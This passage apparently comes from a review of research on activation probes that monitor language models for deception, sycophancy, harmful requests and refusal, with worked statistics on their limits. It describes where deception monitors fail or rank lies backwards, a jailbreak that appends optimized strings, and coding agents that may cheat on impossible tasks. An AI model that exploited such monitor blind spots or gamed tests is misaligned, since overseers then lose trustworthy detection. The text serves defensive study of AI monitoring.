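The Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC in Ying and colleagues' data, but Al Zami and colleagues point out that part of this close fit follows from the definition. If the probe trained on the test dataset is nearly perfect, its scores almost equal the labels. The correlation between its scores and a second probe's scores is then close to the correlation between the second probe's scores and the labels, which already measures how well the second probe works.

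The relation can be written out for two classes of equal size whose scores form bell curves d standard deviations apart:

correlation with the labels = d / √(d² + 4)

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

At d = 1 the correlation between scores and labels is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76. At d = 2 they are 0.71 and 0.92. For correlations from 0 to 0.9, the AUROC stays within 0.03 of the straight line 0.5 + 0.56 × correlation. This may explain the nearly straight line that Ying and colleagues found but had no theory for. In Al Zami and colleagues' table of results, the weighted cosine accounted for 82% of the variation, the plain cosine for 19%, and the correlation between scores and labels for 93%.

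With the labeled examples that the weighted cosine requires, a researcher could also simply measure the AUROC.

### What a pooled probe proves

To look for further evidence of general directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test in which the model hides insider trading. The next few directions, each perpendicular to the ones before, also worked across all the datasets. After deleting these shared directions, the researchers still found directions that worked on one dataset and were near chance on the others. They therefore proposed the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, that general, partly shared and specific directions exist side by side.

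However, a pooled probe can succeed even if the forms of deception share no direction. Suppose each of five forms shifts the activations by 6 standard deviations, in five perpendicular directions. A probe for one form is then at chance on the other four. Adding the five directions and scaling the sum to length one gives a direction with a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with each of them. Every form raises the score along this pooled direction by 2.7 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.97. The pooled probe would still be at chance on a sixth form perpendicular to the other five.

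Ying and colleagues consider this possibility. When they steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, most of the specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. One explanation they offer is that the probe combines specific directions into the general one, but the model uses only the specific ones. The effects were small, so this is weak evidence.

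The useful test for a monitor is whether a probe detects a form of deception left out of its training data. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on five of their six datasets and tested each on the sixth. The average AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. Without the hardest dataset, in which the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, the averages were 0.915 and 0.758. If the directions for the different forms were all perpendicular, training on more forms would not produce this gain. Ying and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which training on more than 40 datasets made truth probes transfer well to new tasks.

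More variety in the data doesn't always help. Al Zami and colleagues also tested persona directions, which are differences in means between a model playing deceptive characters and the same model playing honest ones. The characters answered 150 questions from ten families. The direction based on all 150 had an average AUROC of 0.881 across the five Liars' Bench datasets, while the direction from the best single family reached 0.911. Pooling may have worked better in the other study because logistic regression can give less weight to unhelpful examples, whereas a difference in means averages over all of them.

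### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Some of the gap between sycophancy and the other truth types seems to arise during post-training. Ying and colleagues repeated the test on base models, leaving out the ethical examples. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on the remaining four truth types detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. A third, smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. Two Qwen models showed it only when they penalized large probe weights more heavily, so the result depends partly on how the probe is trained.

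The format of the sycophancy examples can't fully explain this drop, because it was the same for both versions of each model. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The experiment shows only a correlation, since post-training changes both the behavior and the activations. Either way, a developer who tests a truth probe on the base model will overestimate how much sycophancy it detects in the chat model. Even in the base models, the AUROC stayed below 0.75.

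### One general probe or many targeted ones

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue that developers should stop looking for a general deception probe. They trained their probes on pairs of instructions, with one system prompt telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to be deceptive. The researchers then inserted the same factual statement as the model's answer in both cases. The probe predicts from the activations which instruction the model received. It doesn't use the last five tokens, so for a sentence about the blue whale, for example, its input excludes the word that makes the sentence true or false.

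To find out what matters in training, they made 2,000 such probes for Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer for 2.7% and the facts for 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

They then wrote a pair of instructions for each of 16 types of deception, including white lies, evasion, bluffing, concealment and forgery, and tested the probes on ten datasets of answers the model had written itself. The standard probe, based on the instruction to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had AUROCs that ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and averaged 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose on separate examples, averaged 0.721. When they picked the best targeted probe for each dataset, the average rose to 0.797.

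The last figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe after seeing its results. On a dataset of about 200 answers, an AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04. If 16 probes were equally good and their errors independent, the best would beat their average by about 0.07 through luck. The probes were tested on the same answers, so their errors are correlated and luck probably contributes less. Natarajan and colleagues also chose a probe on one half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real.

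A fairer test matches each probe to a type in advance. The researchers created a dataset for each of the 16 types and checked whether the probe designed for that type did well on it. The matched probe ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with 3 expected by chance, and beat the standard probe for 12. For some types, including evasion and forgery, many of the other probes also did well. Six of the probes gave such similar scores that they seem to detect much the same thing. Targeting therefore helps, but less reliably than the average of 0.797 suggests.

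These results don't rule out a general probe, because the best single probe was chosen from candidates each trained on one narrow pair of instructions, rather than trained on varied deception. For nine of the ten datasets, a probe trained directly on that dataset scored at least 0.993 on new examples from it, so the information was available in the activations.

The lowest score, 0.374, comes from a dataset in which the model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The standard probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies classified it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe reacts to answers that depart from what the role calls for. That would also explain the expectation-inverted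 results, where telling the truth goes against the user's request.

The small effect of the layer is an average and may hide large changes on individual datasets. Al Zami and colleagues list results for probes trained on the same kind of instruction pairs at two layers of Llama-3.3-70B:

| Form of lying | AUROC at layer 20 | AUROC at layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading a user of something false | 1.00 | 0.97 |
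| Lying on instruction | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Hiding insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Denying knowledge of hazardous answers | 0.12 | 0.94 |

A developer who checked only the first two forms could choose either layer, but both layers give a monitor that ranks one of the other forms backwards.

### Deception with and without an instruction

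Deployed models are rarely told to deceive, but most training data contain such an instruction. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two situations in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt contained a scenario and a true fact, followed by a question about the fact. In the instructed version, the prompt also included an instruction to answer honestly, make something up or leave something out. In the spontaneous version, the scenario only gave the model a reason to deceive, and another language model judged whether the model had deceived.

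A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. The best AUROC for transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception was 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception itself. The plain cosine between the two deception directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, but cosine is symmetric, so it can't explain why transfer worked better one way than the other.

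The labels are a more likely explanation. In the instructed data, a case counts as deceptive because of its prompt, so a probe can score perfectly by detecting traces of the instruction. Those traces are missing when the model deceives without being told to. A probe trained on spontaneous cases has to use some other feature, which the instructed cases apparently share. Luikham's related explanation is that noisier labels in the spontaneous data made the probe rely less on features specific to that setting.

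Luikham also trained classifiers to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. After training on instructed cases, the classifier identified 99.5% of spontaneous honest answers, but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. A monitor that detects deception in general with an AUROC of 0.918 may therefore still fail to identify which kind it is.

The results also depended on the choice of token. At the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer, even a probe trained on spontaneous deception scored only 0.604 on new cases of the same kind. Monitors that use only this token, like Duan's, would miss most such deception.

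These results come from one model and from scenarios that another language model wrote. They suggest that it is better to train on uninstructed deception, but such examples are hard to collect. Luikham's scenarios, for example, produced few outright fabrications.

### What wording alone can detect

A probe can transfer well because both datasets contain the same words. Researchers can measure this by training an ordinary text classifier on the same examples, without activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) did this for a well-known 2023 study of truth directions, using classifiers that count short sequences of characters and words. On two datasets of number comparisons, the text classifier was 97–99% accurate, so a probe trained and tested on them provides almost no evidence about the model.

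Across datasets, the picture was different. A text classifier trained on the number comparisons was 49% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 97%. Garg expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over the text classifier that a probe achieves:

(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

On another pair of datasets, the text classifier was 50% accurate and the probes were 96–99% accurate. So shared vocabulary doesn't fully explain why truth probes transfer, at least for simple statements. In Ying and colleagues' data, some false statements differ from the true ones by the word "not", which could help a probe transfer across several truth types. Training a text classifier on one type and testing it on another would show how much this helps.

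A transfer test only rules out a probe's reliance on cues that differ between the datasets. In *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), a deception probe trained on lies about geography had an AUROC of 1.0 on lies about science and history, and the other combinations of subjects also gave 1.0. But all the prompts for lies used the same introduction to a fiction game, while the prompts for honest answers were short, direct questions. Searching the text for that introduction would also have given 1.0. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned the prompt template.

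On the dataset about hazardous questions, a detector can score well from wording alone. For Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the dataset's 139 lies are denials of knowledge, and checking whether the answer contains a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues also scored the dataset with 1,000 random directions, and the middle 95% of their AUROCs extended up to 0.926. When lies and honest answers use very different words, their activations are so far apart that many random directions separate them, so an AUROC of 0.5 is too low a baseline for such data.

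Two of the three main persona directions scored above 0.91 on the full dataset, but mostly because of the wording of the denials. A stricter test therefore used only the cases where the whole answer was "I do not know the answer". The model did know the answer in 78 of these cases and didn't in 112. On this test, the three directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, below the 0.733 that random directions could reach.

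A different direction did better. The researchers took 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details of real places, and added the same denial after each. The difference in means between the two groups scored 0.793 on the identical answers. The method also exceeded the random range on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma. The lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so the topic may account for part of this result. Still, the results are some evidence that activations contain information about a lie that the wording of the answer doesn't.

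### Deception missing from the training data

The evidence suggests that different forms share part of their signal, and that the size of the shared part varies from one form to the next. Truth probes transfer between kinds of statements even when text classifiers fail, probes trained on spontaneous deception detect instructed deception, and training on more forms improves detection of a form left out. These results are evidence against the strongest version of the claim that no general direction exists. The opposite claim, that training on enough variety would produce a direction that covers every form of deception, has less support. Ying and colleagues' pooled probe was trained on data that included sycophancy, and probes trained without it reached only 0.62 in the chat model.

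Tests on deception outside the probe's training data support this. In Al Zami and colleagues' tests, a probe trained on instruction pairs scored 0.971 on lies that Llama-3.3-70B had told under new system prompts. They also applied probes of this kind to eight datasets from a lie-detection competition, which included models fine-tuned to deceive and models told to lie. The average score was 0.784, which would have placed fifth among 30 entries. Scores ranged from 0.505 to 0.895, with the lowest on games of Blood on the Clocktower, in which some players have to hide their role. On six of the datasets, the probe scored above the range of random directions, but by 0.06 at most.

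The two explanations lead to different monitors. If forms of deception share little, the developer needs a probe for each, as Natarajan and colleagues recommend, which raises the false alarm rate. With 16 independent probes that each flag 1% of harmless cases, about 15% of harmless cases trigger at least one. To bring the total back to 1%, the developer has to raise each threshold from 2.33 to 3.23 standard deviations above the harmless mean. For a form that shifts its own probe's score by 3 standard deviations, detection then falls from 75% to 41%. A single probe built from the sum of 16 perpendicular directions would catch only about 6% of each form. If all 16 forms moved the activations in the same direction, one probe would catch 75% and the other 15 would add nothing.

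Neither design helps with a new form that is perpendicular to everything in training. Ying and colleagues recommend broader training data, which can make a new form more likely to overlap with a known one, but they warn that new kinds of deception may still evade the resulting probe. A developer can estimate the risk by leaving each known form out of training in turn, testing on it, and looking at the worst result as well as the average. The estimate will be too optimistic if the next form differs more from the known ones than they differ from each other. The reversals in these experiments are a particular concern because an alarm triggered by high scores won't catch a form that the monitor ranks backwards.

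## Experiments on refusal and harmfulness: one direction or several

Research on refusal, like research on deception, raises the question of whether a concept has one direction or several. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues claimed that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models. They computed it as the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, taken just before the model's answer. Intervening along this direction changed whether the model refused. Later studies found several directions with this effect, while studies of detection reported that one direction separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly.

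### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions that control refusal. Instead of averaging activations, they began with a random vector and adjusted it step by step until interventions along it had the desired effect. They then extended the search from single vectors to cones. A cone is the set of all directions that one can make from a few perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N by adding them with weights that are never negative:

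r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

The cone is a quarter of a plane with two vectors and an eighth of a three-dimensional space with three, like the corner of a room. The definition excludes negative weights because reversing a direction that strengthens refusal would weaken refusal. Every direction in a refusal cone has to control refusal, not only the vectors at its edges.

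Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. They found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest sampled directions became less effective with each added dimension, especially in the smaller Qwen models. The edges of a cone are 90° apart, so two researchers could find perpendicular directions that both control refusal.

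But a cone doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose that only one direction v affects refusal, and that v₀ is a perpendicular vector of the same length with no effect on the output, as in Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument about steering. The vectors v + v₀ and v − v₀ are then perpendicular, and for any weights

λ₁(v + v₀) + λ₂(v − v₀) = (λ₁ + λ₂)v + (λ₁ − λ₂)v₀

Steering with this sum has the same effect as steering with (λ₁ + λ₂)v, so every direction in the cone strengthens refusal even though only v affects it. Each edge has 71% of the effect of v at the same length. In a five-dimensional cone built the same way, each edge has 45% of the effect, which could partly explain why larger cones are weaker.

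Wollschläger and colleagues have better evidence for several mechanisms. They noticed that intervening on one direction in early layers changed how strongly a perpendicular direction appeared in later layers, so they looked for directions that stay unaffected by interventions on each other at every layer. They found several that also control refusal, each weaker than the last. In one Gemma model, intervening on several of them together had a larger effect than intervening on one. They acknowledge that optimizing all the directions toward the same target answers may limit how different the mechanisms are. The experiments also tested only interventions, so a developer can't use a refusal cone to determine how many monitors to build.

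### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether different reasons to refuse have different directions. They compared 11 categories of requests. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover harmless requests that the model can't properly answer, for instance because information is missing or the user treats the model as a person. The last, over-refusal, comes from a test set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

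Each direction is a difference in means between 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones, at the token just before the answer. Joad and colleagues describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, with several pairs close to perpendicular. Their full results for Gemma 2 9B show a clearer pattern when grouped by type:

| Pair of categories | Pairs | Average cosine | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
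| Both safety | 15 | 0.77 | 0.51 to 0.92 |
| Both unanswerable | 6 | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.80 |
| One safety, one unanswerable | 24 | 0.47 | 0.13 to 0.72 |
| Over-refusal and any other | 10 | 0.38 | −0.06 to 0.72 |

All the nearly perpendicular pairs combine an unanswerable category with a safety or over-refusal category. A harmfulness monitor doesn't need to flag a request just because it is incomplete, so these pairs aren't evidence of a gap in its coverage. The differences among safety categories matter more. The lowest cosine between two of them is 0.51, for general harm and unqualified professional advice. If requests for such advice shifted the activations by 3 standard deviations, with equal noise in every direction, a monitor for general harm would catch 21% of them at a 1% false positive rate, while a monitor built for them would catch 75%.

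Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between the categories' directions. When Joad and colleagues drew new samples from the same category, the resulting directions had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99 with each other, although samples from the smaller categories must share many prompts, which would raise the cosines. Topic doesn't explain the differences either, since each category covers many subjects, and one subject, "politics and law", appears in all 11.

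The choice of harmless prompts probably affects the cosines. Ten of the categories used the same harmless pool, and subtracting the same harmless average from two category averages makes the resulting directions more alike. If the three averages are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60° and have a cosine of 0.5, even if the categories have nothing in common beyond their difference from the harmless pool. A typical cosine near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence for a shared refusal component.

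The source of the prompts may matter too. The harmless pool and the general harm prompts came from the WildGuardMix dataset, while the prompts for the four unanswerable categories came from CoCoNot. The general harm direction had an average cosine of 0.24 with the directions for those four categories, compared with 0.64 for CoCoNot's safety direction. Some of the similarity may therefore reflect how the two datasets word their prompts. Category still matters, because the CoCoNot safety direction was closer to the safety directions from a third dataset, with cosines above 0.8.

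### Similar steering from different directions

Despite these angles, strong steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse nearly all prompts, including harmless ones. Llama and Qwen models behaved similarly for most directions. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one control for whether the model refuses, and that the choice of direction mainly affects how it refuses. When they steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as a person, all 25 refusals they classified were based on the limits of an AI. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% were based on the request being unclear, and with the safety directions most were based on harm. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where safety was the most common reason even with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person.

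Part of the similarity is a ceiling effect, since refusal rates can hardly differ between directions once the model refuses everything. At about a third of the highest strength, Gemma refused 91–99% of harmful prompts with every direction. But it refused 38–40% of harmless prompts with the four directions for unanswerable requests and 56–82% with the other seven.

To explain why the effects are so similar, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary, which here had 16,384. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features whose activity rose most often on refused harmful prompts compared with answered harmless ones. At layer 20, any two lists shared between 767 and 977 features, whereas two random lists would share about 61. Eight categories had ten or fewer features that appeared on no other list,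 while CoCoNot's safety category had 87. Joad and colleagues interpret this as a shared core of refusal features with additions for particular categories.

The size of the core is uncertain. If fewer than 1,000 features differ between refused and answered prompts, tied features unrelated to refusal fill the rest of each list, and these may be the same in every list. The paper also reports that all 11 lists at this layer have 893 features in common, which is impossible because one pair of lists shares only 767. A shared feature can also respond to different kinds of requests in different datasets. One responded to requests for hateful or defamatory messages in the combined data, and to requests for unsupported media formats in the CoCoNot data. A developer monitoring this feature couldn't tell which kind of request had triggered it.

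### One direction for harmful requests

The best evidence for a single direction comes from detection. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested 12 small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, from four families. Each family included a base model, a chat model and a modified chat model that no longer refuses. Llorente-Saguer computed directions for each model from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then tested them on 670 other harmful prompts and 750 harmless ones, including 250 that resemble harmful requests. Two of the three harmful test sets had no part in training.

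The difference in means had an average AUROC of 0.975. Adjusting that direction to better rank the training examples raised the average to 0.982. On the two new sets of harmful prompts, the adjusted direction still averaged at least 0.96. For comparison, Llorente-Saguer ran the same test on language models trained as safety classifiers, including WildGuard and ShieldGemma.

| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
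|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, 12 models | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Adjusted direction, 12 models | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Adjusted direction, last token, four chat models | 0.993 | 90.8% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) | 0.939 | 30.4% |
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 99.6% |

The adjustment added only 0.007 to the AUROC but 9 percentage points to detection at a 1% false positive rate. Depending on the model, the difference in means caught between 53% and 87% of harmful prompts. These figures use a threshold chosen on the test data, where 1% of the harmless prompts is only seven or eight prompts, so a threshold fixed in advance could perform worse.

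Directions also transferred between versions of the same model. In three families, the base model's direction had an AUROC on the chat model within 0.010 of that of the chat model's own direction. The exception was Gemma 3, whose harmfulness direction turned by 73° between the base and chat versions. The AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.922, and detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 75.1% to 17.5%. The chat model's own direction still worked, so the information was still present in the model.

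Llorente-Saguer also tested whether the signal lies along one direction by deleting the difference in means from the activations and fitting a new direction to the rest. In the four chat models, the average AUROC fell to 0.598. This drop doesn't show that all harmful requests share one direction, because the deletion makes the harmful and harmless averages identical on the training data. A new linear direction can then do little to separate harmful from harmless prompts, however many kinds of harm there are. For example, if harmless prompts average (0,0), hate speech (3,1) and fraud (1,3), the harmful average is (2,2). Deleting the direction (1,1) moves hate speech to (1,−1) and fraud to (−1,1). The harmful average is then (0,0), the same as the harmless one, although the two kinds of harm still lie in different directions.

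Another result weakens the idea of a unique direction. For the same chat-formatted prompts, Llorente-Saguer compared a direction computed from each coordinate's highest value across the prompt with one computed from the last token. The two were 73° apart on average, yet both had AUROCs of about 0.99. Each also worked on activations collected the other way, with average AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.94. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the direction a probe finds is specific to how the activations are read. As with Ying and colleagues' truth probes, a large angle did not prevent transfer, which is a reason to interpret Joad and colleagues' angles cautiously.

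The test prompts were probably easier than those a deployed model receives. They were single, cleanly formatted English requests without suffixes designed to defeat a monitor. All the prompts in the main harmful training set were direct instructions ending with a full stop, which the harmless prompts almost never had. Punctuation alone would have given an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed it. The baselines did not include a text classifier like Garg's, so part of the remaining signal may come from wording.

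### One direction per domain and language

In a second paper, *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) trained a separate linear probe for each of eight domains, including law, finance and cybersecurity, and for each of 16 languages. They argue that what counts as unsafe depends on the setting. Their results support one direction within a domain, which is a narrower claim than the title suggests. Their main experiments don't test whether a direction from finance works in education or whether one from German works in Thai.

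They reported detection as F1, which combines the share of unsafe prompts that the probe flags with the share of its flags that are correct. They gave no detection rates at 1% false positives. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, a logistic probe reached an F1 of 0.99 in finance, 0.98 in law and between 0.80 and 0.83 on social media. Its scores across the 16 languages ranged from 0.75 in Arabic to 0.84 in German. It scored 0.75 on subtle hate speech.

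On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.67. On such a set, a probe that misses unsafe prompts as often as it flags safe ones would flag 20% of safe prompts at an F1 of 0.80 and 1% at an F1 of 0.99. The finance result may therefore hold up at a strict threshold, but most of the language results probably wouldn't.

Ermellino and colleagues also claim that the direction has a causal role. They moved the activations of unsafe prompts against the probe's direction and scored them again with the same probe, which classified nearly all of them as safe. But moving an activation by α against a probe's weight vector w always lowers its score by α times the length of w. A random direction has little effect on the score because it is nearly perpendicular to w. The test doesn't measure the model's output, so it can't show whether the model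 uses the direction.

### Harmfulness and the decision to refuse

Part of the dispute arises because researchers use similar contrasts to study harmfulness and refusal, which are different things. A model can answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Llorente-Saguer cites a 2025 study by Zhao and others that found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. Steering along the two signals had different effects.

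Llorente-Saguer's adjusted directions detected harmful requests almost as well in the models that no longer refuse as in the original chat models. The AUROCs differed by at most 0.007 in the detailed results, slightly more than the 0.003 given in the paper's summary. A monitor can therefore detect harmful requests even when the model no longer refuses them.

Joad and colleagues also compared directions while holding harmfulness constant. The usual refusal direction comes from a contrast like Arditi and colleagues', between refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones, which differ in both harmfulness and refusal. The direction between refused and answered harmless prompts had a cosine of about 0.10 with the usual one, or 0.39 when the reference directions came from another dataset. The direction between refused and answered harmful prompts had a cosine of about 0.5 with the usual one.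 The usual direction thus seems to reflect a good deal of harmfulness as well as refusal, and a developer who uses it to monitor refusals may miss refusals of harmless requests.

### What a shared direction costs

The two sets of results are also compatible for harmful requests alone, because a direction can fit some categories imperfectly and still have a high AUROC. Joad and colleagues' six safety directions have an average pairwise cosine of 0.77. If a developer scales each to length one and adds them, the sum has length √(6 + 30 × 0.77), or about 5.4, where 30 counts each pair in both orders. Dividing this length by 6 gives an average cosine of 0.90 between the combined direction and the original six.

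Suppose again that each category shifts the activations by 3 standard deviations. A separate monitor for a category has an AUROC of 0.98 and catches 75% of cases at a 1% false positive rate. For a category with the average cosine of 0.90, the combined monitor has an AUROC of 0.97 and catches 64% at the same rate. It does worst on general harm, where the cosine is 0.79, the AUROC is 0.95 and it catches 52%. A researcher could reasonably conclude from the AUROC that one direction is enough, but a developer who has to keep false positives at 1% would catch almost a third fewer cases of general harm than with a separate monitor.

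Separate monitors would need higher thresholds to keep their combined false alarms at 1%, as in the earlier example of 16 deception probes. If the six monitors made independent errors, each would catch about 53% of its own category. In this example, the combined direction does better than that on average and about as well in its worst category. So one direction can work better for related harms even when each harm has a measurably different direction. The advantage would shrink for categories further apart.

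## Monitoring with hundreds of directions, or without a fixed list

One direction can cover several related harms, but someone still has to think of those harms first. A longer list of concepts would cover more, but the main obstacle has been data. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) want to monitor models for a broad set of concepts. They began with ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, which they chose "somewhat arbitrarily". The dataset for each concept has between 8,296 and 15,350 examples. A language model labeled the examples, and the researchers refined its instructions until it was more than 90% accurate on at least 360 examples labeled by hand. Other researchers can reuse the datasets on any model, but building them for a thousand concepts would be a very large project.

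### One sentence per concept

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, reduced the human work to writing one or two sentences to describe each concept. Each entry on their list is a pair of opposites, because a concept's name alone doesn't determine a direction. For example, the description for "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking" contrasts an agent that works toward the intended goal with one that exploits the reward system for credit.

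A language model turns the description into stories. It invents a setting and writes two stories in it, one for each side of the pair, with the same characters and constraints. The researchers vary the language, the genre (diaries, news reports and fables, for example), the setting and the model that writes the stories:

5 languages × 10 genres × 10 settings × 2 models = 1,000 stories per side

Each pair therefore has 2,000 stories, and 1,036 pairs have 2,072,000. They cost about $500 to generate, or 48 cents a pair.

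Scherbakov and colleagues computed each direction as a difference in means over the stories, leaving out the first 50 tokens of each story. They did this for the base and chat versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B. With 1,000 stories per side, the directions are highly reproducible.

The 1,036 pairs fall into 148 classes. Twenty pairs concern aligned and misaligned behavior, 19 concern truthfulness, 14 concern prompt attacks and 6 concern hidden backdoors. Punctuality and styles of humor have three pairs each. Computing all the scores at one layer of a model with 4,096 dimensions takes about 4 million multiplications per token. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion to process the same token, so the extra computation is negligible.

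The directions separate new stories almost perfectly, but so does a simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs, which had a median AUROC of 0.986 on the English stories. Tests on a language left out of training provide better evidence. The directions' median AUROC on the missing language was at least 0.997, and a direction can't separate Mandarin stories using English or Russian vocabulary. For ten pairs, Scherbakov and colleagues also replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns and recomputed the direction. Eight of the ten new directions had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The lowest cosine was 0.78, for a pair about utilitarian reasoning.

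### Finding the concepts in real text

To test the directions outside the stories, the researchers used 128,000 real conversations between people and chatbots and 128,000 web passages. For each side of each pair, they took the 128 texts with the highest scores and marked the tokens where the score was most extreme. A second language model then judged whether at least one marked passage clearly expressed the concept.

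Every pair had at least one confirmed example in each of the three model families. Between 1,025 and 1,030 pairs, depending on the family, had at least 16 examples in one of the two sources, and between 920 and 953 had at least 64. Broad contrasts of style, such as formal and casual, had the most examples, while specialized coding concepts and adversarial safety behaviors had the fewest. For Qwen, the pair "safe memory access" and "memory error" had no confirmed examples in the web text. Neither did a pair about child sexual abuse material, because the judging model refused to comment on it. Both pairs had examples in the conversations.

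The evidence is thinnest for the scarce concepts, which include those most important for safety monitoring. The test also provides little information about false alarms. Even in the 128 top texts, about 0.1% of the sample, the judge confirmed the concept in only 49% to 54% of cases. If a developer set each threshold at that level, about half of the alarms would point to text without a clear instance of the concept. This doesn't necessarily mean the detector is inaccurate, since a rare concept may not occur 128 times in the sample. But nobody judged the texts with lower scores, so the share of real examples that the directions miss is unknown.

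### Jailbreaks and coding agents

A long list can reveal signals that a developer would not have thought to look for. Scherbakov and colleagues tested an attack that appends a string of seemingly meaningless characters to a harmful request. An algorithm chooses the string to make the model comply. They compared the average activations before the answer with and without the string. In Qwen, one of the three largest changes was toward "fulfilling ciphered harmful requests", which fits the attack well, but which a developer choosing only ten concepts would probably not include.

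Other labels fit less well. In Llama, the ten largest changes included moves from "inclusive design" to "exclusive design" and from "guilt" to "innocence". Neither describes the attack, and both may appear because their directions overlap with those of more relevant concepts. The researchers warn that a high score may come from a nearby or correlated direction. They also averaged the activations over all prompts before computing the changes, so the result doesn't show how many individual attacks a monitor would catch.

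In another experiment, three chat models worked as coding agents on two tasks that had no honest solution. One task required a function to add up 100,000 numbers in under 0.0001 seconds. The other contained a test that contradicted the written specification. Each model attempted each task 32 times, and the researchers tracked all 1,036 scores from turn to turn. In Qwen, the scores for sycophancy and confirmation bias rose when the agent ran its tests and fell when it wrote code. In all three models, the score for fear rose as the task went on.

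These curves can help form hypotheses, but they aren't a test of a monitor. For each model, the researchers picked the layer and token position with the clearest contrast between writing code and testing it. They also measured each score relative to its mean and spread over the whole episode, which a live monitor can't know until the episode ends. Because the curves average over episodes, they don't separate agents that cheated from agents that gave up.

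A large dictionary doesn't remove the need to select concepts either. To study how reasoning goes wrong, Scherbakov and colleagues compared 571 correct and 127 incorrect solutions to math and science questions, but ranked only a fixed set of 16 reasoning concepts.

### Who writes the list

Large sets of directions existed before *From Stories to Features*. In 2025, AXBENCH compared detection methods on hundreds of concepts. In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew and others introduced the use of generated stories and computed each emotion's direction relative to the average of all the other emotions.

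Scherbakov and colleagues object to that choice of contrast. Most of the other emotions are negative, so a direction for calm computed this way mainly represents pleasant versus unpleasant feeling, and it changes whenever someone adds an emotion to the set. Contrasting calm with a named opposite, such as anxiety, avoids both problems. Their directions did reproduce one of the emotion study's results. Certain scores rose with the dose of a painkiller in a prompt, but stayed almost flat when the same kind of prompt mentioned a growing number of steps walked.

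Both approaches start with people naming the concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues drafted their descriptions with the help of language models and decided on the final versions themselves. A model can suggest risks that the researchers overlooked, but if it learned about risk from the same literature they did, it will probably miss many of the same risks.

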